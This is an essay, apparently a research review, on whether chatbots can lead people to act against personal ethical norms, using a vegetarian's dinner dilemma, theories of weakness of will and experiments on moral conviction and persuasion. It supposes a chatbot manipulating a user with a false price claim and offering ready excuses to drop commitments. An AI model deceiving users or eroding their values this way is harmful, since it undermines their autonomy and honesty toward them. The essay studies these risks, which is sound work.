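# Can Language Models Persuade People to Break Their Own Ethical Norms?

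## What it means for a model to make someone break their own norm

A language model is an AI system trained on text that writes replies, including arguments and advice. People ask chatbots built on these models practical questions, some of which touch on ethical rules they already live by, such as not lying or not eating meat. Experiments are the main way to find out whether a reply can lead someone to act against such a rule, but the results are hard to interpret without some idea of what counts as breaking one's own norm. A person can end up doing something they had sworn off in several ways, some more alarming than others.

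Suppose a woman has been vegetarian for ten years because she thinks it is wrong to kill animals for food. An hour before a dinner, she learns that the host, who doesn't know she is vegetarian, has spent the afternoon cooking lamb. She describes the situation to a chatbot and asks what to do. The chatbot replies that the lamb is already dead and cooked, that one plate won't change what any farmer does, and that refusing may hurt someone who meant to be kind. She goes to the dinner and eats the lamb.

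The chatbot may not have made her break her own norm. Perhaps she would have eaten the lamb anyway. Perhaps she no longer thinks eating meat is wrong, in which case it's odd to call the norm hers. Or perhaps she has always made exceptions for hosts.

### Her norm and everybody else's

A personal norm is an ethical rule that a person accepts as binding on their own conduct, whatever others do. *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior* (Bašić and Verrina, 2020) distinguishes it from a social norm, a group's shared view of what is appropriate. The two conflict at the dinner. Most people would probably say that a guest should eat what the host has cooked, but the vegetarian thinks that she shouldn't eat lamb.

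Bašić and Verrina measured the two separately. They asked people to rate every possible move in four money games (in one of them, a player splits €10 with a stranger) from very inappropriate to very appropriate. People did this once by the opinion of society and once "according to your own opinion and independently of the opinion of others". About four weeks later the same people came to a laboratory and played the games for real money. Both sets of ratings predicted what they did. The model behind the analysis is a sum:

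U(a) = V(π(a)) + γS(a) + δP(a)

Here *a* is an action and V(π(a)) is how much the person values the money it brings. S(a) is how appropriate they believe society finds the action and P(a) is how appropriate they find it themselves, both on a scale from −1 to 1. The weights γ and δ are how much they care about each.

With made-up numbers and no money at stake, eating the lamb at the dinner might score 0.6 on the social norm and −1 on her personal norm, while declining it scores −0.4 and 1. If both norms have a weight of 1, the totals are −0.4 for eating and 0.6 for declining, so she declines. If the thought of the host's face triples the weight on the social norm, the totals become 0.8 and −0.2, so she eats, even though her personal norm hasn't changed. A chatbot's reply could therefore change what she does either by changing what she thinks of eating meat or by making her give more weight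 to the host's feelings.

Splitting €10 is very different from keeping to a diet for ten years, and a rating can predict behaviour without causing it. Schwartz (1977), in *Normative influences on altruism*, a founding text on personal norms, argued that feeling obliged to act on one's own norms leads people to help others. He acknowledged that the research had shown only associations, but he thought these were partly causal because they appeared mainly in people whose personality favoured acting on norms.

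A personal norm also differs from a moral judgement, which is a verdict on how right or wrong an act is. The vegetarian may think the host has done nothing wrong. Louise, a 23-year-old Danish vegetarian whom Wendler (2025) interviewed for *Eating Outside of The Box*, found it strange to refuse dishes at a host's table and "try to push my values on others". The distinction matters for interpreting the experiments, which usually record a rating of some act on a scale, often an act by a stranger in a story. A chatbot might lead the vegetarian to judge meat-eaters less harshly without changing what she eats.

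Her norm is also a moral commitment, meaning a personal norm combined with a standing intention to keep it when that requires sacrifice. Moral conviction, which psychologists measure by questionnaire, is the sense that one's view rests on right and wrong rather than taste. Someone can have strong moral conviction without intending to sacrifice anything for it. In *M K Gandhi an Autobiography*, translated by Mahadev Desai, Gandhi is unsympathetic to the worry that nobody can make such a commitment because views change. He thinks anyone who hesitates to take a vow for that reason hasn't yet seen clearly that the thing must be given up.

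Persuasion is changing what someone thinks or does through communication that they remain free to reject. The chatbot's remarks about the lamb are persuasion unless they work by deceiving her or bypassing her reasoning, which would make them manipulation. A nudge shifts behaviour through a small change in how a choice is presented, without forbidding anything or altering the stakes much. Suppose she asks the chatbot to draft a message to the host, and the draft says how much she looks forward to dinner but leaves out her diet. The draft contains no argument, but sending it unchanged is now the easiest thing to do. Nudges can also favour the norm. Bašić and Verrina cite experiments in which prompting people to think about what they personally believe is moral changed their subsequent decisions.

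### Four routes to the same plate

There are four ways in which she might come to eat the lamb.

The chatbot's argument, or a month of such arguments, might convince her that killing animals for food isn't wrong, so that she gives up the norm and no longer objects to eating lamb. This may be rare even among people who go back to meat for good. Econlib (2013) quotes a survey of former vegetarians, about half of whom had first stopped eating meat for ethical reasons. Only two said that a change in their view of killing animals had led them to start again, and most still cared about the ethics. The survey is old and quoted second-hand, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that people can stop being vegetarian without giving up the belief behind it.

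She might make an exception, keeping the norm but setting it aside tonight because something else matters more. People often do this without a chatbot. Rosenfeld and Tomiyama (2019), in *When vegetarians eat meat*, surveyed 243 American vegetarians and vegans, and 124 of them (51%) had eaten meat since taking up the diet. Of the 63 who gave a reason, 22 had done it to make a social situation go smoothly, including 12 who hadn't wanted to be rude or a burden. Only six reported open pressure from other people. One 40-year-old woman takes a little meat when someone has lovingly prepared it for her. She wrote that she doesn't like how she feels afterwards, "But I would dislike being rude, even more."

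Or she might decide that the norm doesn't cover the case. She objects to killing animals, but the lamb is already dead, so eating it kills nothing. One woman in the survey argued nearly the same about steak and chicken salad she had quietly taken from a relative's refrigerator, saying that no animal would suffer because the food was going in the garbage anyway. Gandhi did something similar with more at stake. He had sworn off milk after learning how people treated cows and buffaloes to get it. In *The Rowlatt Bills and My Dilemma*, a chapter of his autobiography, he is ill, his doctor wants him to drink milk, and his wife remarks that surely he can't object to goat's milk. He agreed to drink it. By his own account, he kept to the letter of the vow but "sacrificed its spirit", since the vow by natural implication covered the milk of all animals. Years earlier he had eaten eggs for a few days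 despite a vow, because a diet reformer held that eggs were not meat.

Finally, she might lapse, meaning she eats the lamb while still thinking it wrong. Another woman in the survey, aged 30, had steak with friends on a special occasion, "felt dirty" and swore to herself that she would pass next time.

So the baseline is high, and any claim about chatbots has to be about what they add to it. The 51% is probably too high for someone like the invented vegetarian, though. Rosenfeld and Tomiyama recruited partly with an advertisement asking whether people were cutting back on meat, which must have drawn in some fairly relaxed vegetarians; one participant wrote that he couldn't care less about moral obligations and was vegetarian for his health. Earlier studies that they review found stricter adherence among people who had given up meat out of moral concern for animals and among those with more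 years on the diet, and she belongs to both groups.

Wendler objects to talk of violations and lapses. Twelve of the 15 Danish meat avoiders in his study mentioned eating something outside their diet. Freja, a vegan, bakes with friends while they watch a television baking contest, and on those evenings "the vegan thing is sort of de-prioritized". Wendler attributes such exceptions to clashes with other commitments, such as being a good guest, rather than to a lack of commitment. That seems right for many exceptions. If the vegetarian's rule was already "no meat, unless refusing would hurt a host", she keeps it by eating the lamb. But someone has to ask her about the rule before the dinner, because afterwards an old exception and a newly invented one will sound the same. Bašić and Verrina's study is a decent model, since it left four weeks between asking about norms and observing behaviour.

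### Weakness of will

Philosophers call this lapse akrasia and have argued since Plato about whether it is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out Donald Davidson's 1970 definition, the starting point for most of the later debate. Someone acts akratically in doing *b* if they do *b* intentionally, believe that an alternative *a* is open to them, and judge that, all things considered, it would be better to do *a*.

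Two plausible principles seem to rule out intentionally breaking one's own norm. The first is that if a person wants to do *a* more than *b* and believes they are free to do either, they will do *a* if they intentionally do either one. The second is that if they judge *a* better than *b*, they want to do *a* more. Together, they imply that nobody intentionally does what they judge worse when they believe they are free to do what they judge better. R. M. Hare accepted roughly this conclusion. For Hare, someone who eats lamb after saying they ought not to either never fully held that norm or couldn't resist the desire. If Hare is right, there are no real lapses, and the quickest way to learn a person's norms is to observe what they do.

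Davidson answered by distinguishing two judgements. "All things considered, declining is better" relates the option to a body of reasons, much as a detective might say that the evidence so far points to the colonel. "Declining is better" is unqualified, like a verdict of guilty. The vegetarian who lapses makes the first judgement but not the second, so neither principle forbids what she does. She is still irrational, because she violates what Davidson called the principle of continence, which is to do what you judge best on all the available reasons. Critics thought this didn't go far enough. Michael Bratman imagined Sam, who is drinking heavily and says flatly that it would be best to stop, but goes on drinking. Sam seems to have made the unqualified judgement. The critics are surely right that people like Sam exist, and the vegetarian could be one of them.

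Of the four routes, only the lapse is akratic on Davidson's definition. A person who has given up the norm, made an exception or decided that it doesn't cover the case does what she judges best at the time. This is a strange result, because it means people can avoid akrasia by persuading themselves, before they act, that the act is best.

*How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (Holton, 2003) gives an account that covers more of these cases, and uses meat as its example. A man who is convinced that all the arguments favour giving up meat, but doesn't give it up, is akratic. Holton thinks he is also weak-willed if he has repeatedly vowed to stop and keeps succumbing, but not if he cheerfully admits the inconsistency and has never intended to stop. The difference is a resolution, an intention that a person forms partly to defeat contrary desires they expect to have later. Weakness of will is the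 unreasonable revision of a resolution in response to those desires. The revision must be unreasonable because some resolutions are silly. Someone who resolves to go two days without water just to see what it feels like, and drinks after one, isn't weak-willed, and continuing would be mere stubbornness.

A moral commitment includes a resolution, so this fits the vegetarian well. Suppose that ten years ago she foresaw this sort of evening, with a kind host and an awkward silence, and resolved to decline meat anyway. Her resolution was then meant partly to help her resist the wish to avoid awkwardness. If that wish leads her to make an exception, she is weak-willed, even though she approves of eating the meat while she does it.

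Holton adds a qualification in a footnote that may matter more for chatbots than anything else in the essay. A person who becomes convinced, even unreasonably, that the premise behind a resolution is false can drop the resolution without weakness of will, provided that the conviction isn't a rationalisation triggered by the tempting desires. The same three sentences about the lamb might therefore show her, on a quiet afternoon, that she had never thought about animals that are already dead. But if she read them an hour before dinner, while looking for an excuse to drop her resolution, she would be more likely to use them as a rationalisation.

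Timing also matters because, on Holton's account, reconsidering a resolution can be enough to lose it. Holton distinguishes revising a resolution from reconsidering it, which means suspending it while one thinks, and from rehearsing it, which means only reminding oneself of it. When temptation is strong, a suspended resolution is easily lost. The desire can also corrupt the person's judgement, so that they do what they judge best at the time but not what they would have judged best in a cooler moment. Asking a chatbot "what should I do?" an hour before dinner is a clear case of reconsideration. On this view, some of the risk comes from opening the question at all, before the chatbot has replied. Even a reply in favour of vegetarianism might not be safe. Holton cites experiments in which dwelling on the benefits of holding out made people more likely to give in, at least when the rewards on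 the two sides were close.

Neither account settles what ordinary people mean by weakness of will. *What in the world is weakness of will?* (May and Holton, 2012) reports experiments on the everyday notion and concludes that it is a cluster concept, whose application depends on several factors. Both accounts are still useful here. If the vegetarian lapses, she breaks her norm on any view that allows lapses. If she makes an exception or decides that the norm doesn't apply, she breaks it when the norm, as she held it beforehand, covered the dinner and the new reason attracted her because the dinner tempted her. If she gives the norm up, she is better described as replacing it, unless that conviction was also a rationalisation.

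### Corruption or improvement

The lapse is the clearest breach of the four, but it may not be the worst. Alison McIntyre, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that people who give in and admit it have failed to manage themselves, while those who give in and then decide it was fine have also lost sight of their reasons. She calls staying clear-headed while giving in "a modest accomplishment". The woman who felt dirty after the steak will still have her norm at the next dinner.

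Kant had a similar worry. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, he describes a tendency to quibble with strict duties and cast doubt on them until they suit what we wanted anyway. *Kant on Misology and the Natural Dialectic* treats this "natural dialectic" as a kind of moral corruption that can undermine a person's ordinary grasp of what morality demands. Gandhi's decision to drink goat's milk looks like a case of it. His wife and the doctor offered him a reading of his vow that allowed the milk, without telling him the vow was mistaken, and he accepted that reading because he wanted to live. Language models seem worrying for the same reason, since they can produce fluent readings of this sort as often as asked.

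But some norms are bad, and a person who is argued out of a bad norm has improved. The standard example is Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, a runaway slave, but can't bring himself to do it. Huck acts against his better judgement, and that judgement is morally wrong. Philosophers such as McIntyre and Nomy Arpaly use cases like this to argue that akratic action can even be rational, because a person's judgement about what is best is only one of their beliefs and may conflict with everything else they know and feel. Traditionalists answer that Huck's reasoning is still defective, however well things turn out, because he acts against his own conclusion. That objection doesn't apply to someone who has been talked out of a bad norm, though. If someone had shown Huck that Jim was nobody's property, his judgement would have matched his action.

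Saying that a chatbot got someone to break her norm against eating meat is not yet a criticism of the chatbot. Readers who think eating meat is fine may feel she was freed from a scruple, while those who think it's wrong will feel she was corrupted. Even if they disagree, we can ask whether she in fact acted against the norm as she held it, and whether the reasons that persuaded her would still seem good to her when she was calmer.

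### The argument for concern

The case for worrying about language models here comes down to four premises.

1. Language models persuade. The evidence to look for is a set of experiments in which people who read a model's arguments end up with different views from similar people who didn't.
2. Their persuasion reaches moral judgement, and not only opinions about products or policies. This needs ratings of right and wrong from people who have talked with a model and from people who haven't.
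3. It reaches people who are committed. Here the experiments would have to recruit people because they hold a norm, or at least measure how firmly they hold it beforehand.
4. Changed judgement, or a ready excuse, leads to action. The test is a record of what people did, since what they say they would do is weak evidence about dinner.

None of the four premises is silly or obvious. Multiplying their probabilities together would underestimate the chance that a model gets someone to break their norm, because the argument includes the words "or a ready excuse". Someone gives up the norm only if all four premises hold, but they can lapse without the second. A vegetarian can still think it wrong to eat lamb, use the chatbot's sentence about not hurting the host as an excuse, and eat the lamb anyway. Evidence that committed people's moral judgements hardly change would count heavily against models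 persuading people to give up a norm, but only slightly against models leading them to lapse.

A model that supplies an excuse may add very little, because people are already good at making excuses without help. One woman in Rosenfeld and Tomiyama's survey felt no guilt about her holiday roast beef because she would soon be back on her healthy diet, and others reminded themselves that wild animals eat meat or that shrimp are simple creatures. Measuring how much a model adds requires comparing people who have its help with people who don't.

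### How to read the experiments

A randomised experiment makes that comparison. Suppose researchers recruit 200 vegetarians who have a dinner coming up and randomly assign each to talk with either a chatbot that argues for eating what the host serves or one that discusses train timetables. The second group is the control group, which gets a neutral text or conversation so that researchers can isolate the effect of the persuasive one. Vegetarians who choose to ask a chatbot about dinner may already be wavering, and would have eaten more meat anyway. Random assignment spreads these people about equally across both groups, so a difference in how much meat the groups eat that is too big to be luck must come from the conversation.

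Bašić and Verrina used the method to study how other people's opinions affect choices. They randomly assigned whole laboratory sessions to be private or public. In the public sessions, participants knew from the start that they would have to stand up at the end, give their first name and read out what they had chosen. Across the four games combined, expecting an audience raised the weight people put on the social norm, the γ in the equation above, while the weight on their personal norms stayed about the same.

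When the outcome is yes or no, results are usually given in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If 20% of the timetable group eat meat at the dinner and 32% of the other group do, the effect is 12 percentage points. The same result could be reported as a 60% increase, since 12 is 60% of 20, so it's worth checking which kind of figure is being used. With only 100 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between about zero and 24 points because of chance variation. With 1,000 in each, the range narrows to roughly 8 to 16.

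When the outcome is a rating, researchers often report Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly how far a typical score is from the average). Suppose both groups rate how wrong it is to eat meat at a host's table, from 1 to 7. If the timetable group averages 5.0, the persuaded group averages 4.7, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then d is 0.3 divided by 1.5, or 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that about 42% of the timetable group score at or below the persuaded group's average. With a d of 0.8, about 21% do. The same d can result from everybody shifting a little or a few people shifting a lot.

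## How firmly people hold moral commitments against persuasion

Psychologists were studying whether moral views resist persuasion long before people could ask chatbots for advice. They tried to persuade people with groups of students, printed essays and offers of money. Most of the experiments found that people are harder to sway on an issue they regard as moral than on one they don't. But this only compares people with each other, and a vegetarian who is swayed less than most could still end up eating meat.

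### Conviction, protected values and moral identity

Psychologists have at least three measures that sound like measures of moral commitment, and none of them quite is.

Moral conviction matters most for the experiments on persuasion. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical questionnaire item, which asks how much your feelings about an issue such as eating meat are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). Respondents decide for themselves whether the issue is a moral one. Two people can support legal abortion equally strongly, one as a matter of justice and the other because she wants the option if she has an unwanted pregnancy, but only the first would score high.

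Skitka and colleagues contrast moral convictions with preferences, such as a taste in music, and with conventions. Americans think it's wrong to drive on the left in the United States, for example, but they don't think the British are immoral for doing it. People treat their moral convictions more like facts. Across 21 issues, the strength of a conviction correlated at 0.50 with seeing one's position as objectively true and at 0.44 with seeing it as true everywhere (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

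A protected value is one that a person refuses to trade for anything else. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca introduced the term in the 1990s, and Philip Tetlock uses "sacred values" to mean much the same thing. *Omission and Compromise*, a study of political groups in Italy, describes sacred values as ones that people treat as having infinite or transcendental meaning, so that even comparing them with money or convenience is forbidden. They needn't be religious; a flag can be sacred, for example. The usual test is whether someone would rule out an act no matter how great the benefit.

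Moral identity, a concept from Karl Aquino and Americus Reed, is the degree to which moral traits are central to how someone sees themselves, regardless of the issue. Their questionnaire lists traits such as being caring, fair and honest, then asks how strongly respondents agree that having these traits is an important part of who they are. According to *The Effect of Moral Congruence of Calls to Action*, a plan for a study of online giving, this measure has predicted both how much people intend to donate and what they actually donate.

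The vegetarian shows how moral conviction, protected values and moral identity differ. She would presumably answer 5 on the conviction item, but she might well eat one plate of this lamb if someone credibly promised to spare a thousand others, in which case her norm isn't a protected value. A man who keeps kosher might refuse pork whatever he was offered and still say there is nothing wrong with other people eating it, so his rule would be protected without being much of a moral conviction. Moral identity isn't about meat, so the host who spent the afternoon cooking could have the highest score in the room. A strong moral identity might even make the vegetarian more likely to break her norm, since if she badly wants to be kind, she has a reason to eat what a kind host has cooked.

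A moral commitment includes an intention to keep the norm even when that means giving something up. Only the test for protected values covers such sacrifices, and most of the evidence on persuasion comes from the conviction item instead.

### Four students in favour of torture

People usually go along with a group either because they want it to accept them or because they are unsure of the answer and trust the others to know it. Strong moral conviction should weaken both motives, because people who have it prefer to keep their distance from those who disagree, and they already feel sure what is right. Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012) ran a hard test of this prediction in *Opposing torture*.

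Researchers asked psychology students what they thought of using techniques such as waterboarding and sleep deprivation on suspected terrorists, and kept those who were opposed. Each student then came to a laboratory expecting a face-to-face discussion with four others, before which the group would share their opinions by computer. The four others were fictitious. They declared strong, moderate, slight and strong support for torture, in that order, and the real student always answered last. Afterwards the student "disconnected" from the group and gave an opinion again in private. The researchers excluded seven students who suspected the trick, which left 163.

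On a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to 3 (strongly support), the students' average answer rose from −2.28 before the session to −0.20 in front of the group. Opposition fell in 80% of the students, stayed the same in 17% and rose in 2%. Their private answers averaged −0.23, so they hadn't simply been polite, although they gave these moments later and still expected to meet the group.

Each extra point on the five-point moral conviction scale went with 0.32 points less movement towards torture, even after accounting for how certain students were, how important they found the issue and how far their view rested on religion. But conviction explained only a further 2% of the differences between students. The average student scored 3.7 for conviction and moved 2.1 points, so an otherwise average student with the maximum score of 5 would have moved about 1.7.

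Aramovich and colleagues call this strong support for the idea that conviction resists a majority. It is some support, but "strong" seems generous because the most convinced students still shifted most of the distance the others did. The experiment also had no control group that answered the question twice without facing a majority. Everyone had started out opposed, and people selected for one-sided answers tend to give milder ones the next time, so some of the fall in opposition would probably have happened anyway.

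For about half the students, the third member of the group slightly opposed torture instead of slightly supporting it. Having this mild ally left them 0.86 points more opposed than the other students, a bigger difference than two and a half steps on the conviction scale made. The views of others in the group seem to have mattered at least as much as a person's own conviction, and a chatbot could take either side.

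Earlier experiments by Matthew Hornsey's team, which Aramovich and colleagues review, found that students with strong convictions became more willing to speak out after learning that most of their university disagreed with them. In the 2007 experiments, however, this effect appeared in their intentions but not in their behavior.

### Calling a view moral

Conforming differs somewhat from being persuaded by an argument. Luttrell and Togans (2021) summarise earlier research as showing that the more people moralise an attitude, the less it changes when they read a persuasive case against it. This could be because moral attitudes differ in other ways, such as how much thought people have given them. To test whether seeing a view as moral makes it more resistant to persuasion, researchers have to change whether people see it as moral.

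Luttrell (2016), in *Making It Moral*, describes three experiments that used a small deception to lead people to see their views as moral. In one, 73 students who all favoured recycling wrote down their thoughts about it. A computer program then told each student that their thoughts reflected either moral beliefs or practical concerns. This was supposedly based on what they had written, but the researchers had assigned the results at random. The students next read an essay against recycling, and those told that their thoughts reflected moral beliefs changed their minds less. The essay might have weakened practical views more because its arguments were practical, so the researchers repeated the experiment on 100 adults with an essay that made both kinds of argument, and got the same result.

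The remaining experiment, which also measured intentions, concerned a proposal to make students pass an extra set of exams before graduating. Luttrell reports 138 participants, while Ohio State University's *To strengthen an opinion, simply say it is based on morality* (2016) reports 183. The moral label didn't change what students thought of the exams, but it tied their opinions more closely to whether they would sign a petition or vote for the policy.

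Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than the torture study. But everyone in the recycling experiments was told that their view was either moral or practical, and there was no comparison group that was told neither, so the moral label may have hardened attitudes or the practical one may have softened them. The finding is less comforting if the practical label softened them, because someone might weaken the vegetarian's commitment to her diet by telling her it was really about health and habit, without arguing for meat. The students also accepted a judgment about their own moral beliefs from what they thought was a machine.

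### Offers that backfire

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, studied people with much more at stake than recycling or exam rules: 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed compromise on the issues studied, and some rejected any trade, however great the benefit to their people. Among the settlers, 46% rejected any trade that involved giving up part of the Land of Israel, and the researchers called them moral absolutists.

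Each person responded to one of three hypothetical peace deals, chosen at random. In the settlers' basic version, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank (worded as "Judea and Samaria"). The second added a US payment to Israel of $1 billion a year for 100 years. The third replaced the payment with a Palestinian agreement to give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

Settlers who had only a strong preference against the deal objected less when it came with money, as an economist would expect. But the payment increased outrage and support for violent opposition among absolutists, both settlers and Palestinians. They seem to have taken the offer to pay for a protected value as an insult.

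The symbolic concession had the opposite effect. Among absolutist settlers, it cut the odds of intense support for violence to about a quarter of what they were under the basic deal. Among absolutist students, a comparable Israeli gesture roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. The concessions didn't make people more confident that the deal would work. These values were therefore somewhat flexible, provided that the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

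All of this was hypothetical, and someone angered by an offer might still accept it. *The price of your soul* (Berns, Bell and colleagues, 2012) used real money. In the study, 43 adults chose one statement from each of 62 pairs, which ranged from preferring Coke or Pepsi to being willing or unwilling to kill an innocent person. They could then name a price between $1 and $100 for switching to the opposite statement, or refuse to sell. A roll of the dice decided which sales went through, and at the end everyone signed a printout of their statements, including any they had been paid to switch to.

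On average, people put 59% of their answers up for sale, with individuals ranging from 8% to 100%. When 28 of the participants chose again 6 to 14 months later, 96.4% of the answers they had refused to sell were the same. Participants said they had based 73% of the answers they refused to sell on right and wrong, compared with 28% of those they were willing to sell. A refusal might only mean that $100 was too little, and signing a sheet of paper is very different from killing someone. Still, this is one of the few experiments here in which people gave up money to keep a value, and it suggests that some values are stable.

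Chatbots don't usually offer money, but they do offer reasons about costs and benefits, such as telling the vegetarian that one plate of lamb won't change what any farmer does. If her norm is a protected value, that may be the wrong kind of reason and could even annoy her. Telling her that refusing would hurt a kind host is more like the symbolic concession, because it sets one of her moral concerns against another.

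### Moral arguments against moral views

Moral views may have seemed hard to change because the essays arguing against them didn't make moral arguments. Luttrell, Philipp-Muller and Petty (2019) tested something close to this in *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages*. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Luttrell says the team recruited hundreds of Americans who favoured legalising marijuana, some for moral reasons and some not. Half, chosen at random, read an essay saying that legalisation would be costly and hard to regulate, and the rest read one saying that it would harm marginalised groups and create exploitative industries.

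The more people saw legalisation as a moral issue, the less the practical essay changed their views, which matches the earlier pattern. This pattern disappeared when people read the moral essay. People with moral reasons for their view found the moral essay more persuasive than the practical one, while people without such reasons found it no more persuasive and sometimes less. A study about recycling had the same result.

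Outside the laboratory, too, arguments are more persuasive when they start from what the listener already values. Kaplan, Vaccaro and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, showed 597 American conservatives messages about masks or an unrelated subject. Mask messages that appealed to loyalty, by describing masks as a way to protect the community and America, reduced anti-mask beliefs compared with the unrelated messages.

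These findings narrow the earlier ones without overturning them. Moral conviction protects a view best against arguments that don't address the person's reasons for holding it. A persuader who knows those reasons can choose a better argument, and so can a chatbot once the vegetarian has explained hers. However, a person can stop supporting legalisation after reading a single essay without having to live any differently, whereas giving up vegetarianism after ten years would change how she eats every day.

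A moral conviction can also give someone a reason to break a different norm. Skitka and colleagues review research in which people tolerated lying and even violence when these served an outcome they thought morally right. In an experiment by Elizabeth Mullen and Janice Nadler, people read about a legal decision and filled in a questionnaire with a borrowed pen. They were more likely to steal the pen if the decision had offended their moral convictions. So someone with a norm against lying and a strong conviction about animals may be quite open to the argument that a lie would save some animals. A researcher who measured only the conviction would learn little about how well the norm would resist persuasion.

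### Defending the opposite view

The evidence hardest to reconcile with firm moral commitments comes from research on choice blindness, the failure to notice that what you got isn't what you chose. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* recounts the original experiment, in which people picked the more attractive of two faces and explained their choice. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. They missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and some praised features that only the face they had rejected had.

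Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, secretly reversed moral statements that people had just rated. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale. When participants turned the page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions underneath. For example, "forbidden" became "permitted", but the ratings stayed the same. The experimenter then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them.

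People caught 41% of the reversals as they read and said afterwards that they had noticed a few more. But 69% of them accepted at least one of their two reversed answers, and 53% argued for the opposite of their original view clearly enough that three independent raters all agreed they had done so. Nearly a third of the reversals went unnoticed even when the person had given the most extreme rating possible.

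This seems hard to reconcile with moral convictions that people experience as facts. One response, which is partly right, is that the commitments tested in the park were weak. People with more extreme ratings noticed more of the reversals, as did politically active people when the statements were about current issues. The statements were mostly about what governments and societies should do, and few people base their lives on whether welfare matters more than personal integrity. By contrast, the vegetarian would surely notice if a form said she approved of eating lamb.

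Hall and colleagues asked participants how strong their moral opinions were in general, and the answers made no difference. But Skitka and colleagues argue that researchers must ask about the specific issue, because a person can have strong convictions about abortion and none about email. By that standard, the study didn't measure conviction, so it can't show whether conviction would have protected the participants.

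Weak commitment doesn't fully explain the result, because people failed to defend even extreme ratings. A better explanation may be that they had nothing to resist. They believed the opinion was their own, and the experimenters had assured them that they had no agenda and wouldn't judge the answers. Conviction makes people wary of opponents, but nobody argued with these participants. The trick worked by deception, which makes it manipulation rather than persuasion, so it doesn't contradict experiments in which people could see that someone disagreed with them. It does suggest that people protect their moral views partly by noticing when someone challenges them. Nobody knows whether the reversed opinions would have lasted, because Hall and colleagues explained the trick straight afterwards.

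### A persuader without a motive

This research supports two opposite predictions about language models.

One possibility is that people will resist a model more on moral questions than on other questions, just as they resist other persuaders. The argument is that people with strong convictions feel they already know the answer, so they have little reason to take anyone's word for it, especially a machine's. They also have less to fear from a machine than from a group. The students in the torture experiment were about to sit down with four people who disagreed with them, whereas a vegetarian who disagrees with a chatbot can close it.

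The other prediction is that moral conviction will protect people less against a model than against a person, because the model seems to have no motive of its own. Much of the resistance in these experiments looks like a reaction to the person making the argument. Skitka and colleagues report that people sit farther away from someone who disagrees with them on a moral issue, and that explicit attempts to influence their moral feelings can make them hold their views more firmly. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* adds that people may accept an argument more readily from someone on their own side. A chatbot urging a vegetarian to eat meat has no personal stake in the meal and won't be offended by either choice, so it may put the person less on guard than a pushy relative would.

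The weak point of this second argument is the word "seems", because many people know that a company built the chatbot and may suspect the company of wanting something. Others may find moral advice from a machine faintly insulting, as the settlers found the money.

To test which prediction is right, researchers could measure people's conviction about a particular norm, give everyone the same argument against it, and tell a random half that a person wrote it and the other half that a machine did. In the torture study, resistance rose by 0.32 points for each point of conviction. If conviction protects people whoever wrote the argument, that figure should be about the same in both groups. If it works partly by making people wary of an opponent's motives, the figure should be smaller in the group told a machine wrote it, and the people with the strongest convictions would lose the most protection.

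## Reasons, deference and manipulation in moral advice

How much it matters that a machine wrote an argument depends on how the argument changes people's minds. Suppose a man agrees to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds a stranger online who will pay $300. He asks a chatbot what to do, and it recommends selling to the stranger. If he comes to agree, he may have weighed the reasons in the reply, such as what he could do with another $100, and found them good. He may instead have deferred to the chatbot, regardless of its reasons. Or the chatbot may have manipulated him, for example by telling him falsely that his uncle could get the same model in a shop for $100.

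*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by whether people get reasons they can inspect and reject. Deference is harder to classify, because someone can defer to advice without being deceived, and be free to reject it, but not inspect the reasons for it very much.

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo described something similar in the 1980s. In their theory, people form a new opinion either by thinking about the arguments (the central route) or by relying on cues such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert (the peripheral route). People take the central route when they are both motivated and able to think about the arguments. In a 1981 experiment they ran with Rachel Goldman, students heard a case for compulsory exams before graduation. The strength of the arguments mattered most to students who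 thought they might have to sit the exams. Students who thought the exams were ten years away paid more attention to whether the case came from an expert.

The theory also holds that opinions formed through the central route last longer and guide behaviour better. If the chatbot's advice persuades the man mainly as a cue, he may have forgotten it by the time his uncle comes to collect the laptop.

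The two routes don't correspond exactly to reasons and deference. For example, someone who carefully checks a doctor's record before taking the doctor's word has thought hard but still deferred.

### Taking someone's word on right and wrong

Most deference is harmless. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, give the example of a physicist who says there are more than four phases of matter. People reasonably believe this without checking. But it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a priest or an ethics professor says it is.

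Philosophers disagree about what makes moral deference odd. Alison Hills argues that it gets in the way of moral understanding, which includes seeing why an act is wrong and judging the next case for oneself. A man who keeps a promise to sell to his uncle only because a chatbot told him to has little to go on when the buyer is a neighbour and the better offer is $500. Other philosophers call moral deference inauthentic, or say it falls short of virtue. Landes and colleagues think it is especially inappropriate with language models, which produce likely sequences of words regardless of whether they are true.

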